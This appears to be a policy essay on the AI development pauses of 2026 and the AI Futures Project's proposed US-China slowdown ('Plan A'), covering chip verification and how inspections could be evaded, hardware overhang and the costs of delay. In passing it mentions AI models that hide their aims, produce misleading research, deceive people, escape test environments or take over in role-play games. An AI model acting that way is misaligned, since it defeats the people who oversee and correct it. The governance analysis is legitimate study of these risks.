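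Companies copied some safety practices from their rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he claims that those companies soon take more interest in it. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so gives others a reason to race. The events of 2026 support both views. Rivals copied the evaluators, which took little time, but on the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, no other company responded with a delay of its own.

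### Too small to see in the trend

The capability trend shows no visible effect, which is unsurprising. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a pause that stopped all progress everywhere would have left scores about half a point lower after 11 days and about 1.7 points lower after six weeks. If each model's score has a margin of error of three points, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of about 4.2 points (3 × √2). A pause would have to stop all progress for more than three months before comparing two models could reveal it.

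The pauses of 2026 were much weaker than that, since each affected only one company, and some only part of its work. The flat result therefore can't show that pauses don't work, because it would look the same even if each day of pausing delayed a company's next model by a day.

OpenAI shelved one model in 2026 but did not stop releasing powerful ones in general. It decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, yet by 6 November it had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which carries the company's highest rating for cybersecurity risk, "Critical", according to a headline in Yicai.

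### Could they have stopped for longer?

The year can be read as evidence that developers can stop when they choose to. No law forced OpenAI to interrupt its training, and the company says the interruption put it at a competitive disadvantage. No accident forced Anthropic's November delay either. Anthropic announced the delay only 11 days after listing its shares on the Nasdaq and raising $81.3 billion. New shareholders usually dislike product delays, though the money may have made it easier to wait. In February the company had weakened its written promise to pause, so its policy was a poor guide to its decision to hold back in November.

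The opposing view is that competition keeps companies from pausing longer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The typical model has held the top place on Epoch's index for only about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up nearly all of that lead.

That argument explains why companies would be reluctant to pause for longer, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. OpenAI paused in September to repair its defences and resumed once it was satisfied with the repairs. We don't know what it would have done if they had taken six months. However, the companies paused for problems they could solve in weeks. Anthropic still had no plan to align superintelligence, as Hubinger admitted, and no company paused to wait for one.

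Amodei's position is somewhere between the two. He calls a pause infeasible, but writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Both statements can be true if the first is about the whole world and the second is about one company. The second implies that Anthropic continues partly because of its opinion of the risk, which evidence could change, and not only because of pressure from its rivals.

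The pauses in 2026 showed that competition doesn't always prevent a leading company from stopping. But measuring the effect of the pauses would require a comparison, and we can't observe a 2026 without the Hugging Face attack. Companies also paused because their models were improving fast and behaving badly, so rapid progress after a pause wouldn't show that pausing causes progress or fails to prevent it. Google, which kept launching models throughout the autumn, is a poor control group because its chips, products and starting point are different.

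Events in January will be more informative than any of the earlier pauses. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and by then its competitors will have had at least six weeks to catch up or pull ahead.

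## How much time could a deliberate slowdown gain?

Anthropic put off one model by at least six weeks, and Amodei has asked for a year or two. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to gain ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China adopt "Plan A", a slowdown that each side can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

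Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He also thinks that under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. If the risk is 50% with a race and 15% with Plan A, the two governments acting together could reduce it by 35 percentage points, which gives them a room for choice of 0.35. These figures are based on one forecaster's judgement.

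### What would stop and what would continue

Plan A would ban rapid intelligence explosions, but companies could still sell AI, build data centres and improve their models at roughly the pace of the past two decades. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario and explains it in *Introducing Plan A*, describe these steps:

1. In 2029 the two governments pause AI development for about six months while they set up inspections.
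2. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and let manufacturers sell only to licensed customers.
3. They trace existing chips, mostly through sales records and the size of the data centres that hold them. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
4. They put the chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. Centres that serve customers keep the customers' data private, while centres that train models publish their activity, including training methods and alignment techniques.
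5. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries.
6. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at the level of top human experts until researchers know how to align something smarter. In the scenario this takes until about 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely.

Publishing the research would also spread power, because companies in other countries could catch up. In the scenario, America's share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, according to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

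The plan also includes a way to undo some of the progress if the agreement collapses. Each country could disable the other's new chips by withholding a code the chips need to keep running. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country like Canada. Each could then destroy the new computers without attacking the other's home territory.

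The economy would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the scenario, it grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year with tradable permits for computers and robots, and pay every citizen a dividend. Most of this is a prediction of what would follow from the paper's recommendations. It depends on AI and robots replacing workers as quickly as factories can produce the machines. Someone could doubt that and still support the agreement.

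The added years are mainly for alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years on their own, so Plan A would use expert-level AI to help them. Since those systems might not be trustworthy, companies would run them in data centres the AI can't escape from, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them. Using AI for this research is the riskiest part of the plan, because a model that hides its aims could also produce misleading research. Holding AI at the level of human experts gives people a better chance of catching such a model, though they could still miss it.

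### What inspectors would have to detect

A government could cheat by hiding chips or by misusing the ones it has declared. Hidden chips are easier to detect, at least in large numbers. Few companies make them, so inspectors could use a register of sales to look for missing chips. They could also look for unexplained electricity use, since a secret site with 100,000 H100s would need around 140 megawatts, counting cooling and other equipment. Any of the site's staff might also report it if they had somewhere safe to go, but whistleblowers are harder to protect from a government than from a company.

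Smuggling makes the 98.5% figure look optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's AI compute. To reach 98.5%, inspectors would have to find at least half of that compute, or wait until growth in the world's stock made the old chips unimportant. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

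To catch misuse of declared chips, inspectors have to tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. The two produce different network traffic, because large training runs usually need racks of chips to exchange huge updates, while an answer to a customer is mostly text. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send. Developers could partly evade this limit with training methods that send smaller updates less often.

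Inspectors could also record the traffic and repeat a random sample of the computations on separate machines, to check that the declared program produced the recorded output. If they repeat 0.1% of the computations, a company that runs n forbidden ones goes undetected with probability 0.999^n, which is 37% for 1,000 computations and 5% for 3,000. As long as each computation is small, the company could do very little training before getting caught. But its secrets might leak if the inspectors control the separate machines, and if the company controls them, it might use them to deceive the inspectors.

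Some of these methods are much closer to use than others:

| What inspectors want to know | Method | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips switched off? | Visit and check them by hand | Possible now |
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, visits, location signals from the chips | Records and visits possible now; signals not yet secure against a determined state |
| Are they training a model? | Traffic limits and repeated computations | Parts tested; one to two years from use, by Alexander's estimate |
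| Does a rival's secret research obey the rules? | A sealed device that reports only yes or no | Proposal |
| Is there a secret project? | Power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers | In use for other purposes; reliability here unknown |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is similarly optimistic about basic checks, listing the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and use among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Some of the more detailed methods are still crude. Proving that a rack's memory has been emptied would stop a company from gradually building up a forbidden model there, but when the engineering firm Amodo Design first tested a way to do this, the process took about a day.

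Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Four American companies planned to spend over 70 times the equipment estimate on capital projects in 2026. The political difficulty depends on what governments want to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds workable approaches but warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A limit on training in large data centres may therefore be easier to verify than the promise Trump and Xi made in November about military decisions.

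### A ban with no end date

Some people want to prohibit superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that contributed to superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications.

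The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, also called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, argued for a similar position earlier that year in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He prefers AI tools to AGI and wants hard limits on the compute that anyone can use to train or run a model.

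Plan A is closer to these proposals than it seems, because it also allows an indefinite pause if alignment remains unsolved. The main difference is that, in the meantime, governments following Plan A would deliberately take AI up to the level of human experts and use it. Under a prohibition, they would stop well before that, and developers would have to prove that going further was safe.

Kokotajlo's main objection to a complete halt is that it wouldn't last. The strength of this objection depends on how often such agreements fail. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting 50. If the annual chance is 1%, those figures become 90% and 61%. Alexander compares the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades, with the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his account barely lasted two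 years. Kokotajlo says that evidence of stable agreements lasting decades would be a strong argument for a shutdown.

He also thinks a halt would leave the world more exposed to a secret project, because the open projects would no longer be moving ahead of it. That concern is reasonable, but open progress can also help a secret project, which may steal much of its knowledge from the open ones.

### What delay would cost

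Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, consider any such delay harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Delay also postpones new wealth, which matters most to people who are poor now.

If superintelligence prevented a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, delaying it by ten years would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the population. The delay would still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence ended death altogether, the threshold would be 7.5 points. Kokotajlo would expect Plan A to reduce the risk by much more than either threshold. Someone who puts the total risk below 0.75% must conclude that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented,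 at least among people alive today.

Alexander also argues that Plan A would allow expert-level AI years before superintelligence. He expects expert-level AI to bring enormous growth and medical progress. If he is right, the delay wouldn't postpone most of the benefits that accelerationists want. But it might if regulators were more cautious than they are in the scenario, or if restraint raised the cost of AI as it did the cost of nuclear power.

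Alexander agrees that delay can be dangerous as well as expensive, because the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent. He concludes that the right delay is probably decades, not centuries.

### Better algorithms and secret projects

Limits on compute become less useful as algorithms improve. A secret project with 1.5% of the open projects' compute would need a 67-fold gain in efficiency to do what the open projects can do now. If algorithms improve threefold each year and the secret project gets every improvement, it would reach that point in less than four years. If the agreement slows the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would need more than ten. So Plan A can't work for long by controlling chips alone.

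Plan A would therefore restrict algorithms as well. Companies could look for new ones but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. But publishing a dangerous algorithm would give it to anyone with a secret data centre. Some critics would forbid researchers from sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese spies probably have the American companies' secrets already, and that publication lets rival companies and independent scientists notice danger quickly.

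His reply is convincing for methods that need huge data centres. But if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few hundred chips, noticing the danger quickly wouldn't help much. Alexander concedes that once university-grade hardware is enough, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work. The aim is to solve alignment before then.

Someone could also try to win with today's methods and hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hidden project with 1.5% of the compute would take about 19 times as long. It would need about 19 years to reach superintelligence if the open projects could do it in a year, or 19 months if they could do it in a month.

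Kokotajlo uses this relation to answer people who think a small secret project could succeed quickly. If they are right, the companies' huge data centres could succeed far more quickly, so the current race is even more dangerous than they suppose. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be secure, because if a hidden project needs only 19 months, inspectors have little time to find it.

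### If the agreement collapses

The most serious objection to Plan A may be that it would build up a huge hardware overhang, which could make a later race much faster. Davidson compares its growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as at the start of the decade, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own rule, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

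How bad this is depends on how risky the race would be without an agreement. If the race would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, the agreement would supply the compute needed for one.

The destructible data centres are meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would destroy them, and a few days' hesitation could be too long. The fear of retaliation that deters countries from launching a nuclear attack might here deter them from enforcing the agreement. If China destroyed American data centres after a violation, it would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the United States from rebuilding, and by then much of the economy would depend on them.

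Kokotajlo wants the penalty to harm whoever imposes it, so that nobody uses it in a dispute about tariffs. He argues that governments would accept the harm if they were frightened enough, and that if they weren't, the danger would probably be smaller than it is now. His argument assumes that governments would judge the danger correctly, but he himself says that Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake.

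Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If the deal then broke down, companies would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative", but he prefers to add chips because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. More compute would also let developers use a safer method that was ten times less efficient. Davidson's best argument is that governments could allow more chips later if the freeze turned out to be a mistake, whereas they would find it very hard to give up data centres on which their economies had come to depend.

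Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China by giving it both compute and American methods. If the agreement then failed, China would be in a better position to win than it is today. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

### Who decides, and who decides in time?

A system strong enough to enforce the slowdown might give governments dangerous power. Kokotajlo denies that Plan A requires a global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies. He argues that publication would make it harder for a president or chief executive to train AI to serve a secret agenda, and that avoiding an intelligence explosion would keep a six-month lead from turning into overwhelming power. He admits that a complete shutdown might prevent this concentration of power even better.

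Without a central authority, though, it isn't clear who would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see one another's computers, but has no procedure for deciding how those computers may be used. Kokotajlo expects governments to argue, bargain and threaten case by case, and hopes a more formal process will develop. This may be realistic, but a new capability could remain in use while governments argued about it.

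They may also fail to agree in time. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, but in July Kokotajlo saw an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and by November his group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation. He tentatively suggests requiring the leading companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%.

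If the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up somewhat, but Kokotajlo expects the effect to be small because Chinese companies depend heavily on American advances. He also thinks China would take negotiations more seriously if the United States had already made a sacrifice. His suggestion requires far less trust than Plan A, and Congress could adopt it without waiting for China.

A full agreement could start before the monitoring equipment was ready if governments switched the chips off and sent people to check that they were off. Kokotajlo thinks an emergency programme would then need six to 18 months to build monitored data centres. That would be extremely expensive, since customers would lose their AI services until then. Building the equipment now would avoid much of the cost and might also make an agreement more likely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*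 (2024) argues that countries are much more willing to accept rules they can reliably verify.

### What an extra year is worth

A slowdown reduces the danger only if safety research, law or verification is further along by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. If they slow down as much as AI does, the same problems arrive later.

A simple formula shows how much difference this makes. Let r be the speed of capability growth during the slowdown, as a fraction of its normal speed. Let f be the share of safety progress that depends on having more capable models to study. The rest continues at its usual pace. Compared with the ordinary race, the safety progress made for each step in capability is then:

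relative safety progress = f + (1 − f)/r

Suppose a slowdown halves the speed of capability growth (r = 0.5). If all safety work depends on better models (f = 1), there is as much safety progress for each step of capability growth as there would have been without the slowdown, but it comes later. If half the work depends on them (f = 0.5), there is 1.5 times as much safety progress per step, and if none does (f = 0), there is twice as much.

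For writing laws and building inspection equipment, f is probably close to 0, so even an early slowdown would help. For alignment research f is higher, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But f may be lower now that models can deceive people and break out of test environments, because researchers already have plenty of bad behaviour to study. For the same reason, Plan A's longest pause is meant to come when AI can do much of the research itself but is still weak enough to control.

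People can also waste the time a slowdown gains. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that start from an informal agreement to attempt something like Plan A. These games ended better, on average, than games without such an agreement. But in roughly two of them, as Kokotajlo recalls, the players tightly restricted compute without opening up the research. Few people could work with the models, and alignment advanced little over several years. Then a new American administration removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over.

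These games are weak evidence about what governments would do, since the group that wrote the plan also ran them and a player decided whether the AI was aligned. Still, the failure is easy to imagine in real life. A government could make it less likely by deciding in advance what to achieve each year, such as working inspection equipment or a reliable test for hidden aims, and by refusing to raise the capability ceiling until those goals were met.
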